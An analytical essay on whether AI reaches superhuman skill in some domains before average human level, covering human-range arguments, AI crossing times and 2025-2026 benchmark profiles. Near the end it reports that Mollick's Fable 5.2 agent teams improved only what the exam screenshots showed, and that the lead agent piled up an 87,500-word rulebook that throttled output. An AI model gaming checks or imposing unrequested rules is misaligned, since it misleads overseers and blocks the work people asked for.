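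*My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) contrasts two scales of intelligence. Yudkowsky writes that in everyday life the scale seems to run from a "village idiot" to Albert Einstein, because people deal socially only with other people. His own scale starts with a mouse, followed by a chimpanzee, and then the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. It continues far beyond Einstein, towards minds that nobody has built.

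Yudkowsky's evidence is the design of the brain. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and they differ at most by minor genetic adjustments, which he compares to tweaks to an engine. He thinks the village idiot is much further from a chimpanzee than from Einstein, and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two people apart. When he showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

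The argument, which Nick Bostrom took up in *Superintelligence* (2014), suggests that AI could pass through the human range very quickly. Scott Alexander gives an extreme example in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and of Einstein the next day.

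Shared brain parts are weak evidence that two minds are similar, because mice also have a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on how much the remaining differences between people affect their abilities.

### What a narrow range would mean for the claim

Suppose every domain had an absolute scale on which a mouse scores 0 and all people score between 95 and 105. A machine scores 80 in planning, 100 in vocabulary and 120 in arithmetic. These scores are fairly even compared with the distance from mouse to human, but the machine is worse than the weakest person at planning and better than the best person at arithmetic. If people scored between 20 and 180, the same machine would be well inside the human range in all three domains.

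If the human range is narrow, each human standard deviation is small in absolute terms, so the same machine has a larger spread, *s*, when measured in those units. On the floor reading, a machine in the 20-domain model needed a spread of about 1.7 for an even chance of beating everyone at something. If people were as close together in each domain as Yudkowsky's drawing suggests, even a modestly uneven machine would reach that spread.

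The drawing shows overall intelligence, but the claim is about particular domains. People could be nearly equal in overall intelligence and still be far apart in chess, because some have practised for decades and others don't know the rules. Evidence about the width of the human range therefore has to come from actual tasks.

### The case for a wide range

*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, finds large differences between people on the tasks they care about. The physicist William Shockley reported in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Some people claim that programmers differ by a similar factor, but others dispute this. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students in the United States and Canada, a third of the entrants scored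 zero and one scored 100.

All these people were good enough to enter the field, so most were probably above average. AI Impacts takes this as a sign that the gap between mediocre ability and genius may be many times the gap between no ability and mediocre ability.

People also reach the bottom of the scale at most tasks, since someone in a coma fails at almost everything. AI Impacts has the impression that there are people at every level from complete incapacity to world champion. Physical abilities vary widely too. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and about four times as fast over a mile.

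These ratios depend heavily on where a test's zero point is set. Putnam problems are hard enough to separate very strong students, so a student who scores zero still knows more mathematics than most adults and might score almost as well as the winner on a school algebra test. For abilities with a natural unit, such as running speed, the psychologist David Wechsler found much smaller ratios in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). The best of a thousand people usually outdid the worst by a factor of about two or three.

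AI Impacts doesn't claim to know how common the larger ratios are, and it can't tell how much of them comes from general ability and how much from training or from qualities that have little to do with thinking. The second uncertainty matters less for the claim about superhuman skills than for Yudkowsky's argument, because a machine has to beat the best chess player whether that player got there through talent or practice.

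### Why similar brains can perform differently

AI Impacts also explains how people with nearly identical brains could differ so much in ability. Every child is born with some new genetic mutations. Those that have any effect are mostly harmful, and natural selection takes many generations to remove them, so everyone carries some. If many of these mutations affect the brain, people will differ in ability. How much they differ depends on how often mutations occur, how much harm each one does and how strongly selection favours intelligence.

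None of this shows how hard it would be to design a better brain. Breaking a random part will often make a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random part would improve it. AI Impacts gives the extreme example of someone who is brain-dead, whose brain may have nearly the same structure as a healthy one. An engineer whose AI was at that person's level would still have almost all of the work to do.

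This weakens Yudkowsky's inference, because similar designs can perform very differently. But it also weakens any forecast based on the wide human range that AI Impacts describes, because mutations would produce a wide range whether intelligence was easy or hard to improve. AI Impacts therefore concludes that the variation among people is weak evidence of how fast AI will progress.

### Alexander's explanations

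Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing until he saw Grace's evidence that computers took decades to go from mediocre to outstanding play at chess and other games. To reconcile the two, he first considered mutations. He thought they could explain why people differ, but not why the gap between an average person and Einstein should look so large compared with the apparently immense gap between a mouse and an average person.

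Alexander next considers the evolutionary account of Moravec's paradox, that brains did not evolve for chess or arithmetic. He compares someone doing sums in their head to a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one from the blocks. It works, but it performs only a few operations a second, however fast the computer is.

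Weak chess players may be using their brains inefficiently, while masters have learned to apply much more of their brain's power to the game. Some masters report simply seeing patterns on the board. If this explanation is right, a mouse can't apply any of its ability to chess, and the human range is wide because people differ in how much of theirs they can apply.

This predicts a narrow human range in tasks the brain did evolve for, such as recognising objects and moving around them. Alexander thought driving was a counterexample. His impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers, and he took it as a sign that the human range could be wide even in such tasks. However, driving at motorway speed is hardly what brains evolved for.

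His next explanation is close to the claim about average human level. A self-driving car may be far better than people at judging distances, reacting instantly and not getting lost, and far worse at coping with ice or an animal on the road. Its overall driving would then fall within the human range, even though none of these individual skills is at human level. Chess programs were similar for a while after they first beat the world champion, because people could still play parts of the game better.

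Alexander considered this true but was still puzzled that machines' overall performance falls within the human range so often. A machine that is far above people in some parts of a task and far below them in others could end up almost anywhere overall.

One of his readers, alexsloat, replied that people only hold contests in which both sides have a chance of winning. Nobody organises a match between a person and a computer at compiling spreadsheets, or at charming voters. This would explain much of the coincidence, because we hardly notice the tasks in which one side would easily lose.

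Averaging may also be part of the answer. Suppose a task has ten equally important parts, each scored from 0 to 100, and people's overall scores range from 30 to 70. Each year, a machine goes straight from 0 to 100 on one part. Its overall score reaches 30 after three years and 70 after seven, so it spends four years within the human range, even though its score on any single part is never between 30 and 70.

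Grace (2015) similarly argues in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that if a general AI's many narrow skills pass through the human range at different times, their combined performance probably won't change much faster than the individual skills do. A machine could therefore stay at "average human level" on the balance reading for a long time while being superhuman at half of its skills.

### Humans far beyond the other animals

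Alexander's last explanation, which contradicts Yudkowsky's drawing, is that people may be so far beyond other animals that the differences among people are also enormous. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still much cleverer than any chimpanzee, but most of the scale lies within the human range. An AI that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's 20 and kept improving at the same rate would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's 200.

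The encephalization quotient, a rough proxy for intelligence, compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. It is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. Even if these figures are agreed, which step is larger depends on whether the quotients are compared by ratio or by difference. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger by ratio, a factor of five against three, but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger by difference, five units against two.

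Alexander also compared brain volumes. In a sample of 46 European-American men, they ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450. Chimpanzees' brains range from 275 to 500, so the smallest brain in the sample was 550 to 775 cubic centimetres larger than a chimpanzee's. Alexander treats the two gaps as about the same, partly because chimpanzees weigh less than people. By his figures, the gap among the men is somewhat smaller but still substantial.

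Brain volume is a poor measure of intelligence. Grace puts the correlation between them at about a third, so volume accounts for about a ninth of the variation in intelligence between people. Alexander thinks differences in brain volume probably understate how much people vary in intelligence, because most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without making it smaller.

If he is right about the wide range, it will be harder for a machine to surpass people in any one domain. But he also sees a worrying side to the explanation. Evolution would have taken human ancestors far beyond other animals in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once a species has the right basic design. He compares this to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. He admits that AI had not progressed this way by 2017, when each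 improvement still took a lot of work.

### How long AI took

Crossing times avoid some of these difficulties because they measure the human range in years of AI progress. Suppose AI takes 20 years to go from average to best human performance at some skill. On the floor reading, a machine qualifies when its last skill reaches the human average. The first skill will be superhuman by then only if it reached the average at least 20 years earlier. If the crossing takes two years, a two-year head start is enough.

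AI Impacts first estimated that programs took about 40 years to cross the human range in chess and about 25 to cross most of it in Go, but the chess figure came from a graph whose final part was a projection. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 49 years for chess, based on Elo ratings, which rise and fall with players' results against one another. A beginner is rated about 800 and an average player 1,500, and Magnus Carlsen's record is 2,882. A program had reached about 800 by 1957, although the source for this is uncertain, and the first program rated above every human did so in 2006.

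Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that AI took more than 30 years to cross the human range in Go. Programs played better than beginners by 1987, and AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in 2017. Progress was fastest near the end. Alexander notes that in September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

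AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* estimates that AI took about 38 years to cross that range in draughts (checkers), but describes its data as somewhat unreliable. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) gives about 21 years for the computer game. In limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bets, programs went from better than average to unbeatable in 18 years, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*.

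Two of the cases involve recognising images. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* is about diagnosing an eye disease caused by diabetes. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses a contest in which programs had five guesses at what each photograph showed.

| Task | Starting point | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
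| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Rated above every human, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Better than a beginner, by 1987 | Best human, 2017 | Over 30 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | About equal to the champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 21 |
| Limit hold'em | Better than average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
| Retinal diagnosis | Just below experts, 1996 | Level with experts, 2016 | 20 |
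| Labelling photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

*Time AI took to move between human levels of performance*

The starting and end points differ so much that the times are not directly comparable. Chess and Go come closest to a full crossing. In draughts, the program Chinook won the title in 1994 only because the champion, Marion Tinsley, fell ill and withdrew after six draws. In StarCraft, the crossing wasn't complete in 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten a professional who ranked about 13th in that year's championship circuit. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019) reports that a year later it could defeat 99.8 percent of players, but HotHardware's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster* reports that 50 to 100 people could still beat it.

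Progress in the retinal case covered only a small part of the range, yet it took 20 years by Johnson's dates (about ten in her own summary). In 1996 an algorithm detected 88 percent of diseased eyes and correctly cleared 84 percent of healthy ones. Eye specialists averaged 82 and 95 percent on the same measures, so the algorithm already found more disease but raised more false alarms. By 2016 Google's algorithm scored 97.5 and 93.4 percent, about level with individual specialists overall.

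Even where AI has surpassed the human range in research, the systems people use may still be within it. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a test of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from American veterans. The algorithms detected between 51 and 86 percent of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

### Whether board games are exceptions

Most of the tasks on which machines took a long time to cross the human range are games. Grace acknowledged in 2015 that chess, Go, poker and backgammon were similar enough that they could all be exceptions, even though programs played them by different methods. Machine translation and self-driving cars also seemed to be moving gradually through the human range, but she had no precise measurements for them. The clearest cases of rapid crossing were easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic.

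Games may have an unusually wide human range because people choose competitive games in which practice makes a large difference. A reader of Grace's post compared this to training a language model further on British history, which would make it much better at history questions but might hardly change its general ability. Likewise, the gap between a chess beginner and a champion may come more from decades of practice than from differences in intelligence.

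General AI might also improve faster than the old chess programs, which gained only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled. Grace estimated very roughly that doubling the size of a human brain, a change of about seven standard deviations, would raise intelligence by about two standard deviations, assuming a correlation of about a third between brain size and intelligence. One chess writer had guessed that two standard deviations of intelligence were worth about 300 Elo points.

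At 300 points per doubling, a machine would go from beginner to better than Carlsen in about seven doublings, compared with 35 to 70 at the old programs' rate. The estimate extrapolates far beyond any real human brain and relies on a guess that Grace calls unjustified, so it shows only that game programs may be a poor guide to systems that work differently.

### Faster crossings

The photograph contest suggested that learning systems can cross the human range quickly, but its baselines were weak because the untrained level came from five people and the trained level from the better of two annotators. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* divides performance in the same contest differently and reports four years from beginner to superhuman, defined as half the human error rate.

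ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's harder successor to the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, is a more dramatic example. Human testers averaged 60 percent on it, while the best AI score rose from 3 percent in May 2025 to 84.6 percent in February 2026.

This is strong evidence that AI can quickly pass the human average on a task that isn't a board game, but it doesn't show how long AI takes to cross the whole human range. ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, so the best solvers may well score above 84.6 percent. The first part of the rise, from 3 percent, may also have been below the human range. AI started so low because ARC Prize designed the puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI. Developers could also train their systems for a format they already knew. ARC Prize has since released a different kind of test, ARC-AGI-3.

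*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives a broader estimate by placing human groups on the scale Epoch AI uses to rank models. The groups range from paid online workers to top performers, such as mathematicians who have won the Fields Medal. According to *AI Now Surpasses Human Experts in Technical Domains, Study Finds* (Smith, 2026), an AI-written summary of the work, the best models passed the average person in late 2022, educated people from other fields in early 2024 and specialists in 2025, and were forecast to pass top performers in October 2027.

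If these dates are right, AI took about three years to go from average to expert on technical tests and would need about five to reach the best people. This is much slower than Alexander's one day, but much faster than AI's progress in chess. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from his village idiot towards Einstein. He added that the time was less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years.

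The estimate covers only technical and scientific questions with definite answers. The Policy Lab left out 8 of 38 benchmarks because the tasks that were hard for people were different from those that were hard for AI. This makes it easier to put people and machines on one scale, but it also removes the tests most likely to show that a machine's abilities are uneven. According to *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, ordinary people have mostly taken the easy benchmarks and experts the hard ones, so the distance between the two groups is partly an assumption.

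If AI moves quickly from average to best human performance, the claim is more likely to hold for skills it has only recently acquired. If that takes about five years, a skill that reaches the human average in 2025 could be superhuman by 2030, when the machine's weakest skill might only just be reaching the average. Slow progress through the human range would do little to weaken the claim for chess and Go, because AI has already passed through that range in both games.

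### Animals that beat people at one task

Yudkowsky's line ranks every animal in a single order, so it can't show that an animal is better than people at one thing. A bat can catch a moth in complete darkness by making very high-pitched calls and listening for the echoes. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues, but none of them could catch a moth this way. The bat is superhuman at this task in the strict sense, although it would fail almost any test of general intelligence.

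Much of the bat's advantage comes from its body, since it can produce and hear sounds too high for human ears. A computer's advantage in arithmetic likewise comes from its hardware. In both cases, the ability can be superhuman without the rest of the mind being near human level.

A chimpanzee called Ayumu seemed to be a purely mental example. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa tested him in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007). Five numerals appeared at different places on a touchscreen, and white squares replaced them after about a fifth of a second. Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. He succeeded about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for university students.

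But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In a 2009 study, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice at the same task, and both became about as accurate as Ayumu. He was therefore much better than unpractised people, but not superhuman. Similarly, a machine that beats paid online workers at an unfamiliar puzzle may not be superhuman, since people who had practised the puzzle might do much better.

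Bats show that an animal with low general ability can still outperform people at a single task. A machine could therefore be superhuman at something long before it reached average human level, and it would probably keep that skill as it improved at other tasks. But bats have sonar because their ancestors hunted in the dark for millions of years, and those that heard the echoes better caught more insects. A machine also needs a source for each of its strengths, such as fast hardware, plentiful data or a reward for correct answers.

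## Measured profiles of current AI systems

Bats show that one superhuman skill can exist without general ability at a human level. To find out whether AI is also developing superhuman skills before human-level general ability, researchers would need to score a real system in every domain against the same group of people. Three recent papers propose ways to build such a profile, but only one scores real systems on every ability it lists, and its scores stop at adult level.

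### A score that stops at adult level

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and more than 30 co-authors, divides the mind of a well-educated adult into ten abilities. The division follows Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of mental testing. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, split among narrower skills, and a system that earns all 100 points counts as an AGI. Anyone can give a system the tasks described in the paper and mark the answers by hand.

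| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

*Points out of 10 for each ability*

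GPT-5 earned full marks in reading and writing and in mathematics. It earned none for storing memories, which a tester can check by asking about a film they showed the model last weekend. It also earned none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts, which are part of the 10 points for retrieving memories. In total, it earned 57 percent of the points that a machine with all the abilities of a well-educated adult would earn, which does not mean that it outperformed 57 percent of people.

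*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which quotes a slightly different total of 58 for GPT-5, criticises averaging the ten abilities. A system with any weakness can't reach 100, so the definition of AGI sets a minimum for every ability. Below 100, however, strengths can offset weaknesses. A system with 5 or 6 points in each ability would get about the same total as GPT-5, although its profile would be almost flat.

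In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI had released several newer models, so it is unclear how many of GPT-5's gaps remain in those models.

These scores can show where a machine falls short of an adult, but not where it surpasses one. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned the full 2 points for arithmetic, and a program 97 standard deviations above the average adult would earn the same. The speed score hides even more, because it combines reading, writing and arithmetic with reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. A model that reads a novel in seconds gets no extra credit, but it loses points if it moves the pointer slowly.

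### Placing a system among people

Two Google DeepMind papers from 2026 describe methods that could show a system's strengths as well as its weaknesses. In one, Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on each of their ten faculties and calculating what percentage of a large sample of adults it outperforms. They illustrate this with three invented systems. They don't think existing tests are good enough to profile a real system, because these leave large gaps in areas such as attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Many of the best tests are also public, so the answers may be in a model's training data.

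Morris and colleagues, who proposed the index of unevenness, first convert each of a system's scores into human standard deviations:

$$z'_i=\max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the system's score on task $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the average and standard deviation of people's scores. $C$ is the limit at which they clip extreme scores, so with a limit of 3, a score of +97 appears as +3. Of the five bars in their sample profile, two come from Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in mathematics and visual puzzles, and the other three are made up. They leave measuring real models to future research.

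Anyone who wants a profile of current systems has to piece it together from separate tests, which use very different human comparison groups or none.

### Mathematics

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. About 8 percent of contestants win gold in a typical year, according to *The Pieces of AGI Are Falling Into Place*, from the investment newsletter Banyan Hill. This result puts the system far above the average adult, but it doesn't show that the system outperformed every contestant, let alone every mathematician.

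FrontierMath Tier 4 contains much harder problems, at the level of mathematical research. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports that the model scored 98 percent. Few adults could even understand the questions. But the score doesn't show how Astra ranks among research mathematicians, who would each know some of the fields much better than others.

Open problems provide a more direct comparison, because nobody has solved them. OpenAI says Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, solved two in theoretical physics. A system that solves such a problem has done better than everyone who tried it, though some open problems have had few serious attempts. A list of successes also leaves out the problems the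 system failed to solve. These results suggest that AI is superhuman at some individual problems, but not that it is superhuman at mathematics as a whole.

The case for superhuman speed is stronger. A team of 1,000 copies of Fable 5.2, each working on part of the job, took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check step by step.

### Computer security

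The programmer Simon Willison lists OpenAI's results for Astra on three computer security tests. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, up from 78.5 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, up from 30.3. On SRE-Bench, which requires working out how a program works without its source code, it succeeded on 99.2 percent of tasks within four attempts.

An average adult would score close to zero on all three tests. Astra is therefore far above that average, but so is any competent security engineer. The percentages don't show how many professionals could do as well. The gap between 100 and 42 percent also shows how much a model's apparent level in one field can depend on the difficulty of the test.

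### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests for the opposite pattern, using tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize released it in March 2026 as a set of small computer games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games without preparation, while every leading model scored below 1 percent.

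The score measures efficiency. On each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. An AI gets no bonus for taking fewer actions than the person, so this test can't measure superhuman skill either.

The human baseline in this calculation is the second-best of ten first-time players, a higher standard than the average player. Someone who finished every level but needed 26 percent more actions than that player would score about 63 percent.

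People collectively solved every game, but that does not mean everyone can solve every game. People also collectively solved every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, although the average tester solved only 60 percent. Two to ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Developer's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
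| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

*Scores on ARC-AGI-3*

The March figure comes from Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The two set-ups use different harnesses (the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning and summarised older material, which raised Sol's score about fivefold.

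The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that Astra's 62.7 percent is the figure to compare with Sol's 7.8 percent, because both come from the standard harness. That is right for comparing models, but the developer's harness may be fairer in one respect for comparing a model with people, since a person who lost their train of thought after every move would also play badly.

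However, a harness can raise a model's score on one game without helping it on others. When researchers gave Opus 4.6 a harness designed by hand for a particular game, it scored 97.1 percent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. Astra's harness is more general, but Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers can't use it. ARC Prize adds that these closed, predictable games don't capture the complexity of the real world.

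*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, also reports that on 96 percent of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. In six months, the best AI had gone from almost complete failure to performing better than the average tester.

### Computers, robots and errands

OSWorld tests whether a model can carry out tasks on a computer, such as editing files and moving between programs. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 scored 89 percent on version 2.1 with credit for partly finished tasks, but 55 percent without it. An employer would care more about the lower figure if someone else had to find and complete the unfinished part. Neither figure measures how well an average office worker would do.

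Anthropic's evidence on physical tasks mostly compares AI with other AI. Using camera images, Fable 5.2 controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than other leading models and most systems built specifically for robots. Its demonstrations with real robots include unscrewing a bottle cap. Nearly every adult can do that, so AI is almost certainly still below the human average at handling objects. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* (April 2026) gave making a sandwich as an example of what AI couldn't do.

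This weakness matters only under some definitions. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out physical skills, whereas Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot among the abilities they want to test.

Everyday reasoning is harder to score. A famous failure, such as the chatbots' advice to walk to the car repair shop, doesn't show how well a system reasons on average, and developers can fix it without improving everyday reasoning in general.

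### Mollick's trials

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton business school, tested Fable 5.2 before its release and described the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He defines AGI as "an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. This definition compares AI with experts, requires it to match them at most tasks rather than all, and leaves out physical work and dealing with people. He concluded that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

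In one trial, Mollick asked the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments, and designed a service to tell equipment sellers about public projects before they went out to bid. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped the trial before the business opened, so he was judging only the plan. The model gave it a 20 to 40 percent chance of success.

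Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 for original research. It wrote a paper estimating that company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17 percent when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. On first reading, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But it was 182 pages long, because the model had answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. No person has fully checked the results.

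A third project recreated a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was childish. The model corrected such problems within minutes, but only after he pointed each one out.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), describes a longer trial from the same newsletter. Fable 5.2 directed teams of agents that built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. Some were poor and some repeated the same idea, so Mollick told the agents to stop building and polish what they had. They set an exam in which a new version of a world had to beat the old one in 12 screenshots. When teams began improving only what was visible in those screenshots, the lead agent wrote stricter rules. Twelve days later, the rulebook was 87,500 words long, and output had fallen from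 hundreds of worlds a day to about ten. None of the reviewing agents had questioned whether the rules still served their purpose.

Mollick chose the tasks and judged the results himself, without a blind comparison with human work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the education writer Downes (2026) found the demonstration convincing but couldn't afford to repeat it. The trials are best read as an expert's opinion that one system can do good professional work in several unrelated fields. They also suggest superhuman speed, since Mollick thinks two of the projects would have taken people months, but they don't show work of a quality that no human could match.

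### The profile so far

| Domain | Better than the average adult? | Better than every human? |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | Yes, by far | Not shown |
| Research mathematics | Yes, by far | On some individual problems |
| Computer security | Yes, by far | Not shown |
| Unfamiliar games | Yes, since September 2026 | The test can't show it |
| Office tasks on a computer | Not shown | Not shown |
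| Storing new memories | No, for GPT-5 in 2025 | No |
| Handling objects | Almost certainly not | No |

*What the evidence supports for the best AI system in each domain*

The rows describe different systems, so this profile may not fit any single one. But one developer's models show the same unevenness. Google's Gemini won its Olympiad gold in the summer of 2025, which put it far above the average adult in mathematics. In March 2026, a newer Gemini model scored 0.37 percent on ARC-AGI-3, still far below people at learning simple games.

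That is good evidence for the weaker version of the claim, in which "superhuman" means much better than most people. The best evidence for the strict version is still the experiments on written persuasion, which compared AI directly with champions. In mathematics and security, AI may well be ahead of every human at more than individual problems, but these tests weren't designed to measure that.

No current system clearly passes the floor reading, so nobody has yet observed the machine that Grace described. Current strengths are still relevant because a later system will probably keep them as its weaknesses improve, though it might lose a little. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 scored 85.6 percent on ProgramBench, a programming test, compared with 91.2 percent for the earlier Opus 5.5. But a decline of that size wouldn't reduce a system from far above the average adult to average.

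### The missing average adult

Most of these tests provide little information about how ordinary people would perform. Developers want to know whether a model can replace or help a specialist, so they have little reason to pay a representative sample of adults to attempt research mathematics. The missing data hardly matters for such skills, because the average adult would score close to zero. It matters much more for office tasks and everyday reasoning, where the average adult may do better or worse than the model.

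Comparisons with experts can be misleading too. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very difficult questions in more than 100 subjects. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports a top AI score of 48.4 percent in February 2026, compared with around 90 percent for human experts. But the experts' figure is for questions in their own fields. If the exam had 100 subjects of equal size, someone who knew only one would score about 1 percent overall. So the top AI probably outscored any individual on the whole exam, even though it did worse than specialists in their own subjects.

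Another objection is that benchmarks favour what AI does well. Tests need answers that are easy to mark, and developers can train models on tasks of that kind, so published scores probably overstate how good AI is at everything else. Some tests have the opposite bias. Humanity's Last Exam excluded every question that the models of the time could answer, and ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Neither kind of test is a fair sample of the mental tasks people do, so averaging the scores wouldn't give a reliable overall level.

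Benchmarks may also miss differences that users notice. *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an opinion piece by an AI engineer in Entrepreneur, says that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored nearly the same on several tests but produced work of noticeably different quality. Morris and colleagues suggest measuring unevenness both on benchmarks and as users experience it, and treating a large difference between the two as a warning about the benchmarks.

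### Whether the gaps are closing

To track unevenness over time, Morris and colleagues subtract the index for one generation of a model, $J_{t-1}$, from the index for the next:

$$\Delta J_t=J_t-J_{t-1}$$

From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the spread across the two tasks fell by about 0.6, so the newer model was more even. Scores rose from 41 to 75 percent on the visual puzzles, the weaker task, and from 13.2 to 14.25 points out of 15 in mathematics, where there was little room to improve. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have a spread of only about 0.5, however different its real abilities were. Part of the change may therefore come from the tests' low ceilings.

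The gain on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence that weaknesses can disappear, though part of the gain may be specific to the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

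Sol was an extreme case of uneven ability in July 2026. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto wondered how a model could tackle open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős yet do so badly at games that ordinary people can manage. Within two months, Astra had largely closed that gap. A list of AI's weaknesses can therefore be out of date before it has much influence on forecasts.

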